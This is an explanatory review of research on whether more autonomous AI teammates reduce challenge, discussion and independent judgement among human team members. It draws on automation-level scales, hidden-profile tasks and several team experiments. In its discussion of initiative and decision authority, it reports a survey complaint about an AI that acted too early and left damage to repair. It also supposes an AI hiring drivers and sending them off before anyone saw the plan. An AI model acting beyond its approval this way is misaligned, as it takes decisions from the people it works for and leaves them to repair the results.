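# Does higher AI autonomy reduce challenge, discussion and independent thinking among human team members?

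## What autonomy, challenge and independent thinking mean in a team

An AI teammate is an AI system that works on a shared task with two or more people. It might suggest diagnoses to a group of doctors, help two people photograph targets in a flight simulation, or take part in a hiring committee's group chat. Whoever designs or buys the system has to decide how much it may do by itself. It can respond only when asked, or it can also speak unasked, propose decisions or act without anyone's approval. The usual argument for allowing this autonomy is that the AI will bring up facts nobody thought to ask for. The worry is that it also makes people question less, talk less to each other and judge less for themselves.

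A loss of challenge, discussion and independent thinking matters most when the AI is wrong. A team will stop a wrong proposal only if at least one member forms a different view and says so, and the others listen. If every member doubts the AI but says nothing, the team will make the same mistake as if nobody had doubted it.

Automation researchers had names for this kind of failure long before language models. Overreliance means following an AI, or any machine, when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, traced monitoring lapses and biased decisions to it. Automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output instead of finding and checking information oneself, contributes to overreliance. Skitka and colleagues studied this habit in one- and two-person crews. They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss an event because no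 device flagged it, from errors of commission, where people follow a device's instruction despite contradictory information. With an AI teammate, a team member may make an error of omission by overlooking a risk that the AI's list left out, or an error of commission by accepting a claim that their own notes contradict.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to keep meaningful control of an AI system. Making the system more reliable does not solve the problem. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when the system works but also makes people more dependent on it, so results may be worse when it fails. Most of that research studied an operator watching a machine, so it does not show what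 happens among colleagues.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of machine freedom comes from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could steer submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance while a computer did part of the work. Their scale has ten steps, from fully manual work to a machine that decides and acts alone. Each step is a level of automation. In the form that later researchers usually cite, the levels are these:

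| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
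| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

The scale uses a single number for both how much power the person has and how much information they get. From level 2 to level 4, the person still makes the whole decision but sees fewer options, and so has less basis for disagreeing. From level 7 to level 9, the machine always acts, and these levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

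The scale is also defined for one person. At level 5, the machine acts once "the person" approves. In a team of three, one member could approve while the other two pay no attention, or all three could agree after an argument. Both cases are level 5, but the second involves much more checking.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later refined the idea by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. One hospital system might collect every test result automatically, offer a ranked list of diagnoses and leave the treatment entirely to the doctors. Another might play no part in the diagnosis but run the ventilator by itself. The model starts from the premise that automation changes what people do rather than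 simply replacing them, so it is worth asking which stage a machine has taken over. An AI that gathers and analyses information gives a team more to discuss, while one that chooses the action may remove the occasion for discussion.

Some critics cited by the National Academies committee call such scales unscientific, and others object that they fix the division of work in advance or treat people and machines as interchangeable. The researchers Kaber and Endsley replied that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let experimenters relate a machine's authority to people's workload and awareness, and can change from moment to moment. Their reply seems right for experiments, because without some scale nobody could say that one AI had more autonomy than another. But a scale built for vehicles and control panels has no level for a machine that takes part in a team's discussion.

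### Initiative and decision authority

An AI teammate's autonomy is how much it may do on its own. It has two separate parts: initiative, which is the freedom to speak, search or propose without being asked, and decision authority, which is the power to choose or act without human approval.

Researchers in the field use "autonomy" more loosely. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for a machine that makes decisions independently of human control and can adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) uses "levels of autonomy" to mean the responsibility agents have in decision-making, which is close to decision authority alone.

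Suppose a doctor, an engineer and a logistics officer at a relief agency must choose between two sites for a field clinic. An AI teammate with wide initiative but no decision authority reads the weather records, tells the team chat unprompted that the road to one site floods in spring, proposes the other site and asks the engineer about the water supply. It cannot book anything, and the three people choose the site. An AI with little initiative but a great deal of authority posts nothing during the discussion. When the logistics officer asks it to handle transport, it picks the routes, hires the drivers and sends them off before anyone has seen the plan. The first AI is at level 4 on the 1978 scale and the second is at level 7 or above, although a visitor to the chat would probably call the first more autonomous.

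Office workers interviewed at Microsoft made a similar distinction between contributing to a decision and having the authority to make it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534, of whom 802 rated the qualities they wanted in an AI. One interviewee wanted help exploring the options but added, "I wouldn't want it to make any decision on its own for me." Interviewees also wanted the AI to question their decisions without taking them over.

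Survey respondents disagreed about proactivity, which was one of 17 qualities, out of 75, that more than a tenth of them rated as unimportant or harmful in an AI. But one person who complained about it had an AI that acted too early and left damage to repair. That complaint is about the AI's authority to act, because there would have been nothing to repair if the AI had only spoken too early. The survey covers what people at one company say they want and includes no observations of anyone's performance.

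Experiments seldom vary either freedom. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, and the paper's table of studies lists six under autonomy alone. Researchers also use the word "team" loosely. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also involves some social bonding. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classifies 54 experiments, 34 of which paired one person with one AI. Those 34 can show whether the person defers to the AI, but not whether colleagues talk less to each other, because each team has only one human member.

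The AI in those 54 experiments mostly had little authority. It advised people in 32 of them and managed people in only two. None of the experiments deliberately set people and AI at odds. They therefore provide limited evidence about autonomy. Comparing teams with and without an AI measures the effect of adding a machine member, but to measure the effect of autonomy, the experimenter has to keep the AI in the team and change what it is allowed to do.

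### Information flow, discussion, challenge and independent judgement

Information flow is how much task-relevant information reaches the members who need it. When experimenters hand out the facts themselves, they can measure it closely by recording which facts came up and who knew them afterwards. Information can flow well without much discussion, which here means exchange about the task among the human members. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) used puzzles in which half the clues were public and half private, and allowed followers to write only to their leader. Every clue could therefore reach the leader without any exchange between followers.

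Discussion is usually measured by how long the team talks and how turns are distributed among members. When an AI is in the chat, researchers have to exclude its messages from both measures. It also helps to separate what people write to the AI from what they write to each other, since a busy channel may consist of three people each writing to the AI.

Challenge means openly questioning, doubting or contradicting a proposal, whether a person or the AI made it. To measure it, coders read a transcript, mark each turn that disputes a proposal and note whose proposal it was. A questionnaire on psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will suffer for speaking up, measures a condition for challenge, but people who feel safe may still have no objections.

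A group can also learn a fact without the person who holds it challenging anyone. In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), an experiment on speaking up by proxy among people in the same room, groups chose a university president from three candidates. Every member held some private facts, and sharing them helped the group but carried a social risk for the speaker. If a proxy shares a fact for a member, that counts as a success if the outcome of interest is information sharing, but not if it is challenge by the members themselves.

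Independent judgement is a view that a member forms from the evidence before, or apart from, adopting the AI's or the group's view. The group's decision doesn't show what each member thinks independently, so each must also give an answer alone. In the other task of *Can You Say This for Me?*, participants ranked 15 salvaged items by their value for survival at sea before agreeing on a group ranking. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also tested people alone after a discussion. Groups of three, some with one or two AI members whose manner was supportive or contrarian, discussed a task by text for ten minutes, and each person then repeated it alone. The study compared groups with different members and different AI manners, but did not compare levels of autonomy. Some of the experiments in Hughes and Habli's review ask a person for a first prediction and let the person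 revise it after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Overreliance is clearest when the AI is wrong and a member gives up a correct answer they had reached alone. Moving toward the AI's answer does not by itself prove overreliance, because the AI may have been right or may have given a good reason.

The number of messages a team sends is a poor measure of challenge, though many studies use it because messages are easy to count. Lyons and colleagues, summarising research on human teams, report that strong teams ask fewer questions and still get all the information they need, and that teams whose members offer information unasked generally do better. So when messages drop after an AI joins, the AI may be supplying information people used to ask for, or people may have stopped objecting, and the count doesn't show which. A rise is just as hard to interpret, because forty messages saying "fine by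 me" contain less challenge than one pointing out that the bridge on the chosen route has collapsed.

### A hidden profile, worked through

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. It is useful here because the experimenter knows what the group should find out. Suppose the clinic team is choosing between sites A and B. All three members know the same three advantages of A, and each knows two advantages of B that the others do not. Every advantage counts equally.

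| Who | Advantages of A | Advantages of B | Site ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Engineer | A1, A2, A3 | B3, B4 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Logistics officer | A1, A2, A3 | B5, B6 | A, 3 to 2 |
| All three, pooled | A1, A2, A3 | B1 to B6 | B, 6 to 3 |

In an early vote, all three members choose A. Each judged independently and sensibly from what they knew, but A is the wrong choice.

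Ordinary conversation only partly corrects this, because all three members can mention a shared fact but only one can mention a private fact. If each member independently mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.4, any given advantage of A comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, and any given advantage of B with probability 0.4. On average the group hears 2.35 advantages of A and 2.4 of B, although B has twice as many in total. Researchers call this a discussion bias in favour of shared information, and studies of it form much of the background to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions with a language model as facilitator. Social pressure makes the problem worse, since anyone who praises B after the early vote is speaking against a choice that everyone has just endorsed.

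Sharing a few private facts is enough to reverse the result. A member who hears two new advantages of B then knows four for B and three for A, and switches to B. If each person discloses one private fact, everyone hears two new ones and all three prefer B. If the doctor discloses both private facts and the others disclose none, the engineer and the logistics officer switch and B wins by two votes to one, though the doctor still votes for A.

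An AI with initiative could help here. Before anyone votes, it could ask each member for one point about B that has not come up yet, and three honest answers would settle the choice between A and B. If it has read all three members' files, it could post the six facts itself. But an AI that has only the three shared facts would strengthen the case for A. With the same 0.4 chance of mentioning each fact, it raises the average number of A's advantages in the conversation from 2.35 to 2.61 and adds nothing for B.

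An AI could also do harm by closing the discussion early. For example, if three people are leaning toward A after two minutes, it might post a summary of A's advantages and suggest moving on. If it has decision authority, it can book site A instead of making a suggestion, and the team never discusses the six facts about B in the files.

A team can lose out in a less obvious way even when the AI is right, because its members may not learn why. Suppose the AI has read everything and recommends B, and the team accepts without sharing any facts. B is a good choice, but each member still knows only two of the six reasons for it, and the evidence each of the three holds still favors A. If the AI had misread one of the six facts, only one member could have known. That person would have noticed only if the AI listed its reasons, and the others would have found out only if that person spoke up.

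People disagree about how giving the AI more freedom affects a team like this. Some think that the more an AI proposes and decides, the less its human teammates question, talk to each other and judge for themselves. Others think the opposite, that an active AI draws out facts and objections people would otherwise keep to themselves, so the team knows more and speaks up more. A third view is that the AI's role, manner and interface matter more than its level of autonomy.

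## The view that an autonomous AI quiets its human teammates

The first view is that an AI teammate can do harm even when everything it posts is true. People in a team find out what their colleagues know, and where they disagree, by raising points, answering each other and asking questions. An AI with initiative does much of this before anyone else does, and one with decision authority can also end the argument by acting. This can happen whenever members treat the AI like a quick, well-read colleague who is always available, even if none of them is lazy or gullible.

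### Speaking time and replies

An AI that posts unasked takes up some of the team's time and attention, and it can reduce conversation among people by more than its share of the messages. Suppose the doctor, the engineer and the logistics officer post equally often and in random order. Consecutive messages then come from different people two-thirds of the time, and each time one person has a chance to answer another. If an AI then writes 40% of the messages, also at random, the chance that two consecutive messages both come from people is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that they come from two different people is 0.36 × 2/3, or 24%. The people's chances to answer each other directly have fallen by 64%, although their share of the messages has fallen by only 40%.

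That calculation assumes people ignore who is speaking. In practice, an AI often ends its message with a question, and whoever answers it uses a turn that might have gone to a colleague.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. The experiment involved about 80 undergraduates and compared 17 teams of three students with 16 teams of two students and an AI, a Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with the persona of a peer called Clever Lamarr. Each team had roughly 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit with a storm building. Midway through, the teams learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a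 route.

The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method from 2019. Software represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, so that messages on the same subject get similar lists, and compares each message with earlier ones. It produces six scores for each member:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Participation | The member's share of the messages, compared with an equal split |
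| Internal cohesion | How closely their messages resemble their own earlier ones |
| Responsivity | How closely their messages resemble what teammates have just written |
| Social impact | How closely teammates' later messages resemble theirs |
| Newness | How much they add that has not come up before |
| Communication density | How much meaning they fit into few words |

Responsivity measures whether people take up each other's subjects, so it captures discussion reasonably well but challenge poorly. If the engineer writes that the water at site B is safe, the doctor gets about the same score for replying that it is unsafe as for agreeing.

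The AI participated the most in all 16 of its teams. It had the highest or joint highest internal cohesion in 14, meaning that it kept returning to its own points. Its newness and density were significantly lower than the students', so it added less new information than they did. Its responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly from theirs, which indicates that the students didn't ignore it.

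Students in the AI teams did respond less to each other than students in the all-student teams. Their average responsivity was 0.065, against 0.098. The other person in the chat also picked up less of what they said, with an average social impact of 0.068, against 0.099. Both measures were about a third lower. The content of their messages was much the same, with no significant difference in newness, density or internal cohesion.

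In questionnaires, students in the AI teams also reported a weaker sense of belonging, a composite of feeling valued, accepted and connected. Their average was 4.58, compared with 5.27 in the other teams, a difference of borderline significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Ratings of status, the sense that members shared voice and influence equally, were also lower in the AI teams, and that difference was clearer. Within the AI teams, students felt less valued the more of the conversation the AI took up (correlation −0.52). With only 16 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to nearly zero.

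The gap was there from the start. The researchers ran four tests around the moment when the news about the climber arrived, and none showed the two kinds of team changing differently over time. They concluded that the gap "appears immediate rather than emergent." Tests on 33 teams could easily miss a modest change, but the teams clearly did not start out alike and diverge later.

The main weakness of the design is that the AI teams had two students and the other teams had three. Two people may talk differently from three whether or not an AI is present, and they have fewer people to pick up ideas from. Participation is a share of the whole team's messages, including the AI's, so if the AI has more than an equal share, the students must on average have less. Their lower participation therefore adds nothing to the finding that the AI talked most. SmarterArticles nevertheless treats it as a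 sign that the AI crowded the students out, since one would expect two people to say more each than three.

Group size can't explain the AI's behaviour, because that analysis compares the AI with students in the same chat. It also can't explain the correlation between the AI's dominance and students feeling less valued, since every team in that analysis had two students. But it might explain the lower responsivity, social impact, belonging and status. To find out, researchers would need to compare teams of three students with teams of three students and an AI.

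Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, lists further limits of the study. The AI was a single weak model with one fixed persona, and each of its messages was capped at 50 tokens, perhaps 40 words. The AI teams included only three men. The researchers had no strong measure of decision quality, and they observed the AI's dominance but did not vary it experimentally. Graffius accepts the findings for a talkative AI with little to add, placed in a new group with no defined roles, but doubts that they extend to AI teammates in general.

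An earlier experiment from the same university is larger and fits the theory less well. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, put 179 students into 37 teams of three and 37 teams of two students plus a GPT-4 agent. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. Choi and colleagues call the agent "fully autonomous" because no researcher operated it. It had no decision authority, and after the chat each student submitted the team's answer.

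This AI also dominated the chat, posting 40% of the messages. It averaged 23 messages to each student's 17, and its messages were nearly three times as long. It suggested ways of sorting the items, set priorities and repeatedly asked for agreement, and the students often answered with short affirmations. It scored lower than the students on newness. It was also bad at reading the mood. When a student praised the final list as "fire", the AI explained that fire cannot burn on the moon.

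But the students did not become less responsive.

| Experiment | Score | Students with an AI | Students without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain rescue, 2026 | Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Mountain rescue, 2026 | Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Survival ranking, 2025 | Responsivity | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Survival ranking, 2025 | Social impact | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the survival task, both scores were slightly higher with an AI, but neither difference was significant. This counts against the view that an AI teammate always quiets people. It also weakens the objection about group size, because the earlier experiment also compared two students with three and found no drop. The task may explain the result, since people ranking the same 15 objects will keep naming them, making their messages similar whether or not anyone is listening. The 2025 score also counts responses to every teammate, including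 the AI, so students may have answered the AI more and each other less without changing the total.

*Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster from April 2026, supports the more negative result with self-reports. In a randomised trial, undergraduates in human-only teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than those in teams with an AI.

All of these teams met once. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an AI that decided when to speak. The software limited the AI to about 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd people out, though an equal share in a team of three students and an AI would be 25%. In some teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in others it drew in quiet members. The teams whose AI drew in quiet members rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams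 did at the start, but higher by the end. A bad first session may therefore not predict how the fifth will go. However, every team had an AI, so the experiment can't show whether teams with an AI catch up with teams without one.

### The first framing

Whoever speaks first in a discussion has some control over its topic. If the clinic team's AI opens by saying that the road to one site floods in spring, the next few messages will probably be about roads. The engineer, who knows something about the water supply, then has to change the subject to bring it up. An AI with initiative will often speak first, because it can read the files and write a paragraph before anyone else finishes reading the question.

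Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people pick up an AI's words when they talk to each other. They gave 20 teams of three or four (69 people) 40 minutes on a video call to work out the hidden rules of a puzzle. A voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals, which contained useful hints for half the teams and were misleading or irrelevant for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the voice sounded human or robotic.

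People looking at the same puzzle inevitably use some of the same words, so the researchers isolated the AI's influence by tracking what each team called particular objects. If a team had been saying "diamonds" and switched to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", while its names for other objects stayed the same, they attributed the switch to the AI. On average, the share of mentions that used the AI's term for a central object rose by 6 percentage points. The rise was 15 points with a helpful, human-sounding voice and about zero with an unhelpful, robotic one.

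Teams with the unhelpful assistant still took up its words for peripheral things, such as the gems and symbols, and their use of those words rose 27 points more than in teams with a helpful assistant. So people could discount an AI's hints and still pick up its vocabulary. Most participants did not think the assistant had much ability or authority.

This influence can continue after people stop using the AI. In a second experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 97 people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the task for five minutes, without the AI, with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. Their utterances contained an average of 3.00 words from the vocabulary of the AI they had used and 2.79 from that of an AI with the other style, a small difference.

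These experiments do not establish that adopting an assistant's words makes people less likely to dissent. A shared vocabulary helps a team coordinate, and a person can say "gems" and still reject everything the assistant said about them. Riedl and colleagues also report effects on what the teams paid attention to and how they understood the task, which is closer to the kind of framing that matters here. But they compared kinds of message and kinds of voice, and every team had an assistant that spoke on the same schedule.

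### Answers that look finished

People usually make rough proposals, with gaps that prompt colleagues to add something or object. An AI's proposal tends to come with headings, reasons and a conclusion. Anyone who disagrees then has to find the flaw in a complete argument while colleagues wait, and may have only a vague doubt to go on, so agreeing is much easier. If the AI has already acted, objecting also means asking the team to undo what it did.

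*Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (Zhang, Sun and An, 2025) reports something similar in a design history course in Shenzhen. Twenty-two students took part in three rounds of five-against-five debates over four weeks. Each team could use ChatGPT 3.5 on one laptop. Its replies averaged 640 words, so reading one would take two or three of the ten minutes each team had to prepare.

In interviews afterwards, one student said that the AI gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase." Another compared its output to a ready-made dish. A third said that once the team had built on the AI's framework, the theory felt complete and members unconsciously resisted new ideas. Students read closing speeches from the AI's script instead of developing them through team discussion. They also admitted to listening less closely to their opponents because they were busy with what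 was on the screen. One noted that the AI's answers settled disagreements within the group and saved effort, which is useful if the AI is right.

But other students in the same class said the AI got them talking when nobody had any ideas, and that even its absurd suggestions gave them something to argue about. One team routinely criticised the AI's output before forming its own view. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison teams working without ChatGPT and did not count objections, so their interviews show that a finished-looking answer can stop people thinking, but not how often it does.

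Choi and colleagues noticed a related pattern in their chat logs, where students began to use the AI as a "secretary" once they realised which teammate it was. The students asked it to go over the list again or put the items in order, and to confirm their judgements, such as whether an item was important. Keeping the list is harmless and may even free people to argue, but a student who asks the AI to confirm a judgement is checking with it instead of with the other student. Choi and colleagues interpreted this as people reasoning less and deferring more, but they based that on reading the transcripts and give no count of how often it happened.

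### Questions that colleagues no longer get

Asking a colleague a question reveals part of the asker's plan, which gives the colleague a chance to object to it. That chance is lost when the asker goes to an AI instead. Suppose the logistics officer needs to know how much fuel a generator uses. An AI can answer correctly in a second. The engineer would have taken longer, but might also have asked why anyone was planning for a generator at a site with mains power.

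People seem to be taking many such questions to AI instead of colleagues. In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Werdmuller (2026) summarises a survey of more than a thousand desk workers, which Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026. Trust and coordination within teams "seemed to erode" as these workers relied more on AI and less on colleagues. Werdmuller says both fell by 20% or more.

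SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives further figures from what appears to be the same survey, by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Of the workers surveyed, 83% said they use AI in place of a colleague for quick facts, and 37% for routine chats or check-ins. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues, but 49% said teammates come to them less often because those teammates ask AI first. People can tell that they are getting fewer questions, but they may only be guessing at the reason.

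In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, cited by SmarterArticles, 42% gave round-the-clock availability as a reason for choosing AI over a colleague, and 30% gave speed and quality. The students in Shenzhen mentioned embarrassment. One had been reluctant to bother a teacher with questions, and another liked being able to ask things that might seem silly. People therefore ask an AI some questions they would never have asked a person, and the team loses nothing when the AI answers those.

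The *Harvard Business Review* survey found a correlation, which Werdmuller describes as cause and effect. Downes (2026) replied to Werdmuller's post in one of the same title, *AI can weaken relationships between people*, and suggested only partly in jest that the colleagues should try being better colleagues. Downes recalled a manager who asked someone to help with a coding project and was told "Just use Claude." People in a team with little trust and poor coordination have good reason to ask AI instead of a colleague, which would produce the same correlation. So would heavy workloads, if they make people both too busy to help each other and keener on AI. A survey that questions people only once cannot separate these explanations.

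The survey also provides little evidence about AI teammates, because much of what it covers is private use, where one person asks an AI something and the rest of the team never sees the exchange. In *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?*, Brouwers (2026) reports Josette Gevers's warning that such private chats can crowd out the conversations that help teams coordinate. That is plausible, but when an AI answers in a shared channel, the engineer can at least read the reply and object.

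### Presence and autonomy

The main objection to all this evidence is that it concerns the presence of an AI, or people's habits in using one, rather than the AI's autonomy. None of these researchers compared the same AI at different levels of autonomy.

| Study | What the AI could do | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | Take part in the chat as a peer | Two students and an AI with three students |
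| Choi and colleagues | Take part in the chat as a peer | Two students and an AI with three students |
| Nixon and colleagues, *Out of sync* | Speak when it judged the moment right, within a cap | A challenging role with a supportive one |
| Riedl and colleagues, team experiment | Play recorded messages at set times | Helpful with unhelpful messages, human with robotic voices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer when asked | No comparison; every team had ChatGPT |
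| *Harvard Business Review* survey | Mostly answer when asked | People who turn to AI more with people who do so less |

None of the experiments gave an AI decision authority, so only reasoning supports the claim here that a team stops arguing once a machine can decide for it. There is slightly more evidence that an AI with more initiative quiets its teammates. In the mountain-rescue experiment, students felt less valued the more the AI talked, and an AI with more initiative would presumably talk more and make them feel even less valued. But the AI had the same persona and freedom in all 16 teams, so the experiment didn't compare levels of initiative. The AI may have talked more in some teams because the students there had less to say to each other, and students in a quiet pair might feel undervalued with or without an AI.

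In the classroom debates, ChatGPT produced text only when a student typed a question, yet those students gave the most direct accounts of skipped thinking and resistance to new ideas. If an AI that only responds to questions can have this effect, stopping it from contributing unprompted would not be enough to prevent the effect.

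## The view that an active AI brings out more information and more speaking up

The opposite view is based on how people discuss things without AI. Colleagues often keep useful facts to themselves, agree too early and let senior people set the direction. If that is normal, an AI that interrupts can do less harm to the discussion and could improve it considerably.

Research on human teams supports much of this description. In *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) explain that hospital staff find it hard to voice concerns because they fear embarrassment, doubt their own knowledge and don't want to cause conflict. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 9/11 attacks, before which several US agencies held clues but shared too little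 for any of them to see the whole plot. A good facilitator can help a group pool what it knows, but hiring one is too expensive for most meetings. Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues looked up the fees of 316 American facilitators for *Bringing Everyone to the Table* and found that half charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

An AI is much cheaper and has no career to protect. It can read every message and track who has said nothing. Suppose the logistics officer in the clinic team knows that the airstrip near site B stays open all year, but says nothing because the doctor is senior and prefers site A. If an AI with the airstrip's records posts the fact first, the officer only has to confirm it, which is easier than contradicting the doctor alone.

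On this view, more of the relevant facts reach the team when the AI is active, and people object more freely. There is much more evidence for the first claim.

### A chatbot that knows everything, or a third of it

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested the first claim in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had up to 30 minutes, face to face, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each knew alone. Everyone knew 16 of the 40 facts, and each of three information sheets held another eight.

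The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each sheet listed three good and three bad points for Gamma, and four good and two bad for every rival. Members had ten minutes to memorise their sheets and then had to work from memory.

Some teams could also use a laptop to consult Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team and did not reveal how much information it had. In one condition, it had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other, it replaced a third person, had only one of the three sheets, and recommended one of the weaker candidates.

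| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with one sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 teams of three | 28 teams of three | 28 teams of two |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Mentioned, of the facts everyone knew | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Mentioned, of the facts on only one sheet | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

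The human teams did barely better than the 25% expected by chance. Their discussions rarely changed anyone's mind. Of these teams, 92% chose a candidate whom at least one member had favoured beforehand, including six of the seven that chose Gamma.

With the fully informed AI, initial preferences no longer predicted whether a team would get the answer right. Ten of the 28 teams passed over a candidate whom two members had favoured. These teams mentioned twice as many of the private facts as the human teams did. Most of those facts came up after the team had turned to the AI, and the member at the laptop mentioned the most because they were reading the AI's lists aloud.

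That is a large improvement in information flow, but weaker evidence of better discussion. The AI's recommendation in this condition was correct, so a team that copied it would get the same score as a team that weighed all 40 facts. Zercher and colleagues asked each member for a preference before the discussion, but afterwards asked only what the team had chosen. The results therefore don't show how many members had come to prefer Gamma themselves.

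The teams whose AI had one sheet discussed more facts per person than either of the other groups. They questioned the AI more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed AI did, with remarks such as "I'm not sure if this is correct." They also asked it for advice more often, but usually rejected the advice.

Zercher and colleagues attribute this to social validation, the tendency to trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it. Everything the fully informed AI posted was also on at least one member's sheet. The other AI had eight facts that nobody else had seen, and the recordings show that teams were often more surprised by these than by new facts from a colleague. Their doubts about those facts seem to have extended to everything else the AI said. This fits the lower trust ratings, but the researchers arrived at the explanation after watching the videos and did not test it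 separately.

So an AI can provoke a lot of challenge, at least when people can't check what it tells them. These teams doubted both the AI's recommendation, which was bad, and its facts, which were accurate. The researchers report how 22 of the 28 teams responded to the advice, and 13 of those rejected it. Yet only eight of the 28 chose Gamma, so at least five teams rejected the bad recommendation and then made a bad choice of their own. All eight successful teams had a member who had favoured Gamma before the discussion.

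The two people could have seen that Gamma was the best candidate without the AI's facts. Their own sheets together listed five good and three bad points for Gamma, against four good and four bad for each rival. Poor recall is one likely reason they missed this. In a test before the discussion, members in every condition could list only two or three of the six points they had read about each candidate. The fully informed AI could put every fact back on the screen, which may explain much of its advantage. A printed list of all 40 facts might have helped as much, but no team received one.

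Alex was also not very active. After an opening greeting, it replied only when someone typed a message, and students saw it much more as a tool (4.17 out of 5) than as a team member (2.42). The experiment compared teams with and without an AI, and AIs with more and less knowledge. It is strong evidence that a well-informed AI brings facts into a discussion, but the AI's initiative was equally low throughout. The teams with the less informed AI also had one person fewer. The researchers averaged over members to allow for this difference, but could not remove it.

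### Speaking up in intensive care

The best evidence for the second claim, that people object more freely, comes from a Swiss teaching hospital. Bienefeld and colleagues filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four as they treated a mannequin with a pulse and moving chest for a simulated emergency such as septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that continuously read the patient's measurements and adjusted the breathing support by itself, a job that staff used to do. It had decision authority over one part of the treatment but no initiative in the conversation, because its information reached the team only if someone looked at it and passed the information on.

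Observers coded 9,850 events in the recordings. They counted a member as speaking up if, after getting information from the ventilator or a colleague, the member contradicted what the team was saying or doing. This is close to what this report means by challenge. Two specialists scored how well each team treated the patient, and the researchers split the teams at the median score. They then checked which behaviours came directly after which others. For each pair of behaviours, a score above 1.96 means the second followed the first more often than chance would predict, and a score below −1.96 means it followed less often.

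| What came next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis, after consulting the AI | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Speaking up, after consulting the AI | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| New hypothesis, after consulting a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Speaking up, after consulting a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, looking at the ventilator often led directly to a new idea about the diagnosis or an objection. In both good and bad teams, getting information from a colleague led to these less often than would be expected by chance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel safer voicing a doubt based on information from a machine than one based on information from a colleague.

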